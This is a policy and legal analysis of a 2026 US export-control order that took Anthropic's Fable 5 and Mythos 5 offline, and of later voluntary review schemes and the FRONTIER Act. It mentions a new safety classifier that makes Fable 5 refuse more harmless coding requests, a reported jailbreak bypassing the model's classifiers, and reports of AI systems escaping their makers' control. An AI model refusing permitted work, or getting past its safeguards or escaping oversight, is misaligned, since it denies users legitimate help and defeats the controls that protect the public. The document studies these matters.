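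Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, two weeks after the first. (An analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq gives the interval as one week, which contradicts its own dates.) The letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". He did not exempt Fable 5, which remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic's most powerful "models" were back on a limited basis, but only Mythos 5 was.

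The government therefore released the model with fewer safeguards first. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the underlying model, because they knew who the partners were but could not know who would use Fable 5.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, ending the order after 18 days. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own platforms on 1 July, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. Mythos 5 remained restricted, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about which further partners should get it. That may be what S&P Global had in mind.

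The conditions are less clear than the dates. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* quotes the letter directly but says the specific terms remain undisclosed. Its criticisms come from an interested party, since Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order.

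Anthropic's own list is more concrete. The company promised designated government partners early access to models that materially advance national-security capabilities, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research, and help in developing a voluntary industry standard. It is unclear whether Lutnick's three commitments refer to these promises or to something more.

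Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. But the classifier makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests and pass them to an older model.

Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

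### What an is-informed letter does

Export controls normally work through published rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the goods, software and technology that need a licence, and companies check their products against the list. BIS can instead privately send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on specified exports.

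Commerce has used these letters fairly often, mostly to stop American firms from selling semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters often precede a public rule. Secrecy and speed are useful in such cases because a buyer with advance warning could stock up.

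The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had gone through no interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. A company that receives such a letter can still apply for a licence, so the letter is not formally a ban, but in practice it has the same effect on a product that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

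One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. That suits a new kind of AI model quite well. But the same section also sets out a process of interagency consultation and public notice for identifying such technologies. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, on what authority he had bypassed it. Their letter, Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), contains twelve questions in all.

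The other ground, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, covers exports that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the public record supported a finding of that risk, given what the models could reportedly do, but it found no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

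Commerce could reasonably reply that the ban must be wide because a spy could evade one limited to Russia and China by opening an account elsewhere. But Lutnick did not make this argument in the letter, and it would turn a rule about a few hostile services into a general power over all foreign customers.

### Whether using a model is an export

When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, Anthropic's computers run the model and send back only the answer. Whether anything has been exported depends on which of three possible items is controlled.

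The model's weights are the easiest case, because sending a copy abroad would be an export much like any other. The Biden administration had put weights on the control list, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in 2025. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that a control on weights also wouldn't stop customers from using the model, because they never receive the weights. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, who might be the people needed to repair the safeguards.

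Rozenshtein suggests that the models' answers might be the controlled items. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use other controlled items, some of which are tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 explained how to build such a tool, its answer could be controlled technology. On 15 June, before the text of the order was public, he called the government's legal authority plausible on this basis.

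Bloomberg published the letter the next day, and its text did not support this theory. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick imposed the requirement on the two models by name and did not mention their answers or the controlled items those answers might help produce.

Access is the remaining candidate, and it is the widest and the hardest to fit into existing law. BIS had told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software on someone else's servers was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Legislators evidently thought the government lacked this power, though passing a bill does not prove that it did.

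For foreigners inside the United States, the government must also show that using the model counts as a release of technology or source code. The regulations treat such a release to a foreign person as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or code.

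The government's best reply involves distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If users can extract a model's abilities through its answers, giving them access begins to resemble a slow transfer of the model. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to older software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, a conversation with a model probably isn't a release just because someone could laboriously distill the model from its answers.

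The R Street Institute objects instead that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. This is persuasive for software that people download, but much less so here, because Anthropic's servers were a nearly perfect chokepoint, as the shutdown within one evening showed. The order worked all too well in practice, and the problem was its legal basis.

The government had a sounder option under export law. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control in a temporary category of its list. Every developer could then see whether its model was covered.

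### What a court could review

Congress exempted actions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. Under the exemption (50 U.S.C. § 4821), officials do not have to consult the public before making a rule, and the usual standards for court review do not apply. A challenger can mainly argue that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution.

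Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform around Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that the models were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some sanctions. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

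Commerce imposed the order, negotiated new safeguards and lifted the order in less time than a court would normally need to hear both sides, so no judge decided whether access to a model is an export. The government can use the same theory again, and the next company will still not know whether it is lawful.

### How strong the security case was

David Sacks gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only after the company refused. InfoQ reported that Sacks also wrote that officials wanted Fable 5 back in general release as soon as possible.

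Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the shutdown. The company said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a potential, narrow bypass. It said that a demonstration it had looked at turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and that it had found nothing in a report it believed was behind the order that other public models could not do. The statement did not mention the earlier request that Sacks described.

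Anthropic later tested this claim on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders with Amazon's report could easily check it. Security professionals also sided with Anthropic in an open letter of 14 June, which asked the government to lift the order and commit to a new way of assessing AI risk. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported more than 120 signatories.

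These comparisons only partly address the government's concern, because someone else might achieve more with the bypass than the demonstration showed. That possibility matters more for Fable 5 than for Haiku, because Anthropic says the model behind Fable's classifiers is better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. On the Friday evening, officials could not have been sure what the bypass made possible, so a pause of a few days to find out would have been defensible.

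Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so a rule that any bypass justifies a recall would stop all new frontier models. This is a good argument against such a broad rule, but officials could accept it and still say that a bypass of this particular model deserved special treatment.

Other facts are hard to reconcile with the security case. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had the abilities that Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block, so a bypass of those classifiers gave them nothing new. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and he referred to the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If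 so, the government's own experts did not share the alarm, at least by the end of June.

The public evidence provides some justification for a short suspension of Fable 5, but little for an open-ended order against both models. Classified evidence could change that judgement, but nobody outside the government can assess that evidence.

### The order against Anthropic's own safeguards

On the night it switched the models off, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It had described parts of such a process two days earlier, and the order is a useful test of those proposals.

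The order did resemble the framework in its remedy. Anthropic had accepted that, in extreme cases, an agency might restrict a model already in use and lift the restriction after the developer had fixed the problem, which is broadly what happened to Fable 5.

The order lacked the safeguard of court enforcement, which would have required Commerce to sue and left Fable 5 on sale in the meantime unless a judge ordered otherwise. Instead, Lutnick acted by letter, and a customer had to go to court to get the model back.

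The order also lacked cabined discretion, which would have required a listed violation, such as a finding of significant catastrophic risk by the developer or its independent evaluator. Anthropic had made no such finding. Amazon could hardly count as independent, since it invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, and public accounts of Amazon's report describe a few software flaws and no danger of catastrophe. In defending the order, Kessler said that the government had relied on its own view of the risk, which this safeguard forbids.

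Commerce also did not visibly apply one standard to equally capable models. Rozenshtein cites reports that it had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, and the House members asked whether it had tested any of them. In the same month, OpenAI limited the first release of its next model to approved customers after a request from the government. That measure was milder and OpenAI agreed to it, but it is a partial defence of the department because it suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. The remaining protection, expedited court review, was also absent.

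Anthropic had proposed a provisional remedy for emergencies that would lapse unless a court upheld it. Under such a clause, Commerce could lawfully have taken Fable 5 offline on the Friday night, with no hearing and very little notice.

The evidence would probably not have met the framework's standard for emergency action, which requires an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic said that it knew of no bypass that had led to any harm. But if Congress wrote the law to let the agency certify for itself that a danger was imminent, the same officials could have done so on the same evidence.

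The length of the provisional period would then matter most, and Anthropic did not suggest one. With 14 days, Commerce would have had to defend its order before a judge by 26 June, the day it exempted the Mythos 5 partners. With 30 days, it could have imposed and lifted the same order without going to court. An emergency clause restrains an agency only if the provisional period ends before the company has to give in.

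### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic had proposed these limits partly because it was already in a dispute with the government. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. When negotiations failed in February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would treat it as a supply-chain risk.

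Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March under two statutes that let the department keep suppliers out of its contracts. Anthropic challenged the determination in separate courts, saying that the government was punishing it for its public statements, and the courts have reached different results.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and struck down one of the designations in August as unlawful retaliation. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She gave weight to the fact that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which would be strange if it suspected the company of sabotage.

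The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved statutory ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved. The majority found it enough that Claude had refused some requests and might do so again during a military operation. Unlike the statute in Lin's case, this one did not require hostile intent by Anthropic.

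Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request in a brief of 20 October. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before making the formal determination and had supplied the reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

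The Washington ruling is more relevant to blocking orders than the other, because appeals in a case like Legion's would go to the same court. It does not settle how such a case would end, because judges generally give the government more freedom to choose what it buys than to forbid a company to sell to others. But a court that reads unclear statutes in the government's favour might well accept that access to a model is an export. A developer would also struggle to show that a mistaken assessment of its model was unreasonable.

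### Whether the order was retaliation

Two branches of the administration had now acted against Anthropic within four months, and some observers suspected a connection. Hegseth encouraged that suspicion after the export order by writing that each new day confirmed the Pentagon's decision to throw Anthropic out, as Rozenshtein recounts. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, posted that some things mattered more than "pre-IPO valuation", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. She appeared to be referring to Anthropic's planned stock market listing.

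These posts show that Pentagon officials were pleased, but not that anyone there asked for the order, which came from a different department. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* relays a complaint, from Axios' reporting, that Anthropic had not done enough to "appreciate the ideological differences" with the administration. That is second-hand, and poor relations could explain why a technical disagreement led to an order even if officials didn't want to punish the company. The apparent lack of any similar order against rivals is better evidence of a motive to punish, since Anthropic's tests suggest that the rivals' models could do the same things.

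There is also considerable evidence against revenge as the motive. The complaint started with Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. LBC noted that relations between Anthropic and parts of the government had been improving just before the order. Sacks said publicly that he hoped for a quick solution, and Commerce lifted the restriction within three weeks, when it could have kept Fable 5 offline for far longer. Anthropic called the affair a "misunderstanding".

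Retaliation is possible on this record but not proven, and haste seems more likely. The doubt remains in large part because Lutnick did not explain his reasons. If he had published the evidence and the standard he applied, outsiders could have checked whether another company's model would also have failed it. Without that information, they cannot tell whether the order was sincere or vindictive. Lin could identify retaliation in the Pentagon case because she could compare the government's conduct with its stated fears.

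A blocking power would also be a more effective weapon against a company than a procurement ban. The Pentagon's designations cost Anthropic military business, but the company could still sell to everyone else. The Commerce order cut off every customer's access to its newest product in one evening. The government could use a blocking power just after a launch, or shortly before a company sells shares to the public, when even a brief suspension would be very costly.

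Officials would not need to use the power often to influence developers. Anthropic now operates under commitments whose exact terms are undisclosed, and Commerce can restore the licence requirement if it decides that the company has broken them. That gives a developer reason to be careful about criticising the government or refusing a request, even if nobody threatens it. When Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate with a voluntary scheme, he replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

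## Voluntary government review under the June 2026 executive order

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may voluntarily show their most capable models to federal agencies before release. The order gives the agencies no power to stop a model. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department forced two such models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline.

Trump had nearly signed a similar order on 21 May. The White House had already invited AI executives to the ceremony, but cancelled it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks campaigned against the draft overnight, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump said he did not want a "blocker" getting in the way of the US lead over China. The draft would have given the government 90 days with a model, while the final version allows 30, according to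 Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*.

### The terms of the order

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to do two things. The first was to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are above it.

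The second was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early.

Only cyber ability counts towards the threshold. Larch's model Heron, whose danger is biological, would fall outside the scheme unless its cyber ability also met the threshold. Loss of control and automated research, both of which Anthropic's framework covers, don't count either.

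Under the order, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they plan to give it to other trusted partners. News reports usually described the 30 days as coming before the public release, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* did. If a company planned to let partners in on 1 August and the public on 1 October, the government could have the model from 2 July. If the 30 days were counted from the public release, it would get access only from 1 September, a month after the partners. The 30 days are a maximum, not a waiting period, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) pointed out. A developer can offer five days, and it doesn't have to wait for the results.

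A month's head start is useful mainly for defence. In the same order, Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for companies and agencies to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. If defenders can use a model to find and patch flaws before attackers get it, the model does less damage once released. This applies to software but hardly at all to biological weapons, which may be one reason the order is limited to cyber ability.

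The order's section on frontier models may not be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. This rules out a mandatory approval system like the FDA's for medicines, though some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI".

This clause gives developers limited protection because it restricts only what officials can do under that one section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. Lutnick relied on export law when he restricted Anthropic's models, so he did not breach the order. A third clause states that the order creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer would need a contract or some other law to sue an agency that mishandled its model.

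The companies nonetheless welcomed the order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it "gets the balance right", and a Google executive called it an important step forward, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it but criticised the administration for having "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", Newsday reported. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but noted the extensive government processes it sets up. Another law firm, Taft, said in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) that taking part might become an industry norm.

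### The federal testing centre

OpenAI and Anthropic had for some years been submitting models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. The order does not mention CAISI, but it names CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as one of several bodies to be consulted. CAISI does have a role in the finished framework, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

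The centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. In late September 2026 Trump signed another order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one. Tasks that later proposals give to CAISSI therefore go to the same office, with the same legal powers.

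Those powers are slight. According to SSTI, the administration asked the centre in 2025 to work on guidelines, voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 the centre signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. The results lead to what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements".

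If a model does badly on a test, the centre can tell the developer and other agencies, but it cannot delay the release, fine the developer or require a fix. It could also warn the public until the summer, when it stopped publishing its findings, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

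Sharing test results with other agencies can have serious consequences, though. The Bureau of Industry and Security is in the same department as the centre, and its head cited the centre's work when he defended the export-control order against Anthropic. So a voluntary test can supply evidence for a compulsory order against the company. Trump's June order calls for "appropriate" limits on how the government uses the models it receives. Whether those limits stop officials from passing on a bad result depends on the details of the framework, which are confidential.

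The centre is also short of money and stable leadership. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's total nearer $15 million, because the centre can also spend half of a $10 million government loan. Anthropic's framework would cover companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, which is over sixty times that total. ABC News reports staff departures and repeated changes of leadership. One director was hired and fired within days in April. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

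In October the White House was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official said that coordination with Commerce had been poor. The move might bring the centre more money and attention. Critics worry that political staff could soften its findings to please the industry, and the silence since the summer makes that harder to rule out. Staff who report to the White House could also come under pressure to find fault with a company the president dislikes. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law. That would at least make the centre harder to abolish.

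### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of a request

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is the best available evidence of how voluntary review works in practice. The company previewed the model's capabilities to the government and then, at the government's request, limited access to partners whose names it had shared with officials. It released the model to the public on 9 July.

The framework was not yet finished, since the agencies had until 1 August to write it. OpenAI and the officials had at most the order to work from, and they went beyond it. The order provides for developers and the government to choose early partners together, which is close to what happened, but it gives officials no say over when everyone else gets the model. For those weeks, without having to prove anything, the government got a restriction to approved users, roughly what a court might have granted it under a blocking power.

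OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but the government had forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline that same month. According to Sacks, it did so only after Anthropic had refused a request. Anyone at OpenAI who believed him had to treat the next request as a possible first step towards an order. OpenAI also could not know how soon the suspension would end.

On the other hand, OpenAI may have wanted to stage the release anyway. Altman had praised the order before the trouble with Fable 5. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners in April without a government request, so a staged release was becoming a normal precaution for models with strong cyber abilities. The delay also cost OpenAI only a few weeks of sales.

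A request is voluntary if the company can refuse it and withstand the consequences. By that standard, it is doubtful that OpenAI's consent was voluntary, because a worldwide shutdown just after launch is much worse than a short delay before it, and a rival had just been through such a shutdown. But OpenAI might have agreed freely even if that hadn't happened. The episode is therefore little evidence of how the government would treat a developer that wanted to refuse. The nearest case is Anthropic's, if Sacks's account is right.

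The informality also makes restrictions harder for outsiders to challenge. A customer could sue over Commerce's order against Anthropic, but a business that wanted GPT-5.6 in June had no such option, since OpenAI is entitled to choose its customers. Officials did not have to give reasons for the restriction, and they had published no test the model had to pass to end it.

### A confidential framework

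On 3 August the White House said that the framework was finished, but it did not release the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials also would not disclose who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

Five weeks later, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish it. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), brought together groups that seldom agree on regulation, including Americans for Prosperity, which favours small government, and the consumer group Public Citizen. The groups argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench their models and encourage regulatory capture, and that Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own rules.

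There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train its model to do badly on them and some presumably reveal how the NSA thinks about attacks. ARI and its allies accept that some portions may have to stay confidential. But this doesn't justify hiding how long a review takes, what officials may do with the results or who gets to see them. A small laboratory that wants to know whether its model is covered has to ask the government before it can read what it would be agreeing to.

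### The White House accord

Trump returned to voluntary commitments after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the federal centre, did not sign.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the terms at length. Each company undertakes to do four things:

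1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same thing.
4. Appoint an independent committee of its board of directors to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

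These terms are broader than the June order's because they cover biological and chemical dangers and apply during training, when a model can already do damage if it escapes its test environment. The external auditor resembles the independent evaluator in Anthropic's framework, but it reports to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the accord's four steps involves the government. Anthropic's evaluator would publish its review, and a finding of significant risk would give an agency grounds to go to court.

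The accord is not legally binding. Trump called the arrangement "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. The signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops. Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and gave it 120 days to recommend what the government should do next.

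So far the accord's main value is that rivals have publicly accepted the same list, which makes it harder for any of them to tell Congress that outside audits are unworkable. The accord gives much less indication of whether the audits will be good, because the companies can still choose their own auditors and decide how much to show them.

### Whether voluntary review is enough

Speed is the best argument for the voluntary approach. The agencies produced a framework in about two months, while Congress had still not created a blocking power by October. The NSA can raise or lower its threshold as models improve, whereas a number written into a statute might be out of date within a year. Developers can also release a model on schedule even if the testers are slow, so Sacks's complaint about "a DMV for AI" does not apply.

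Voluntary testing may also produce better evidence. Companies share versions of their models without safeguards partly because they expect help in return. If a bad result could lead directly to a ban, their lawyers would advise them to supply only what the law required.

However, participation is voluntary, and developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to decline. This matters less while a few large companies that want good relations with the government build all the most capable American models. It would matter a great deal if a newcomer planned to publish a model's weights, because the government might not learn of the model until anyone could download it.

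The lack of an appeal matters even though a covered model faces no legal restriction, because every agency will know from the designation that the NSA considers the model dangerous. If officials then ask for a delay, or Commerce sends another letter, the developer will be contesting a classified judgement made against a threshold it may never have seen.

The export-control order also weakens the argument about better evidence. Companies will share unprotected models freely only if they trust the government not to use the results against them, and since June they have had reason to doubt that. A rule stating what the government may do after a bad test would help, even if it let the government block a model in serious cases, because developers could then judge the risk of taking part. The executive branch could publish such a rule in its framework, but a later administration could withdraw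 it just as easily. A lasting rule would have to come from Congress, where several bills would make some form of review binding.

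## The FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's support for binding rules

The most detailed of these bills is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The bill combines disclosure duties with outside evaluation and an emergency power to suspend a model. *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) described it as the strongest federal regulation of AI proposed so far, but said it might not entirely please either safety advocates or big technology companies.

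The two sponsors had released a much longer draft in June, which one safety group thought did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They then split the draft into separate bills, and the FRONTIER Act is the one about catastrophic risk.

### Three tiers of developer

The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it.

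| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
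| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Retain a licensed evaluator for continuing assessment |

The financial figures are three-year totals that include affiliated companies, so the top tier starts at an average of about $1.7 billion in annual revenue. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, supporters say that tying the duties to spending lets smaller innovators avoid "unnecessary federal red tape".

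The bill's emergency power covers every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. In this respect it is better than Anthropic's framework, because a small company could still build a dangerous model. But the power doesn't cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and officials may only raise that threshold. The sponsors tell officials to consider more efficient algorithms when they review the threshold, but such algorithms are a reason to lower it.

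### The licensed evaluators

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, would license the independent evaluators, which the bill calls "independent verification organizations". An applicant would have to submit a plan of its tests and methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry.

The evaluator judges whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. This test is rather permissive. Suppose an evaluator expects Larch's model Heron to bring $20 billion in benefits and puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 100. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on simple arithmetic Heron passes. The test in Anthropic's framework is only whether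 the risk of catastrophe is significant, and a 1 in 100 chance surely would be.

Evaluators report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to say what it will fix, and the evaluator then has a week to judge whether that is enough. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a safety incident. Anthropic's framework doesn't provide for these extra assessments. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

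Evaluators have a reason to be strict because they could lose their licence. The Under Secretary must revoke an evaluator's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate protection, unless the evaluator had spotted the problem and recommended adequate fixes. Losing the licence is nearly the only penalty for a bad assessment, because the bill protects evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct.

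However, the evaluator has little power over a developer that ignores its advice. A developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but the bill sets no fine for leaving a weakness unrepaired. One line directs the Under Secretary to make rules about when corrective action is mandatory, but it doesn't specify who must take that action. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on an internet forum, concludes that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the licensed-evaluator model, welcomed the bill but asked for tools that officials could use before a catastrophe is imminent.

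Trahan has since moved in that direction, outlining revisions on 19 November that would let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). If the final text matches the outline, this power could matter more in practice than the emergency power, because officials could use it while a problem was still small.

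The Commerce Secretary would also hold the emergency power for more than a year before the evaluators supplied any evidence. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers don't need an evaluator until a year after the first one with capacity gets its licence. If the rules take the full 180 days, that requirement would start about 18 months after enactment at the earliest. The emergency power has no such delay.

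### How section 8 works

Section 8 lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order under this section can stop a release, withdraw a model already in use, or halt its development or internal use. The Secretary does not need a finding by an evaluator and so can act on a personal view of the danger, which the limits on discretion that Anthropic proposes would prevent.

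The bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk, "a present or impending catastrophic risk", is broader than the word "imminent" might suggest. Much like SB 53, the bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

Under these definitions, the risk has to exist now, but the harm can come later. If Heron might help someone make a virus next year, that risk arguably exists today. On this reading, nearly every catastrophic risk is also imminent. The sponsors probably meant something narrower, since they called the section "emergency orders", and a judge might agree. The sponsors could settle this by stating how soon the harm must be expected to occur.

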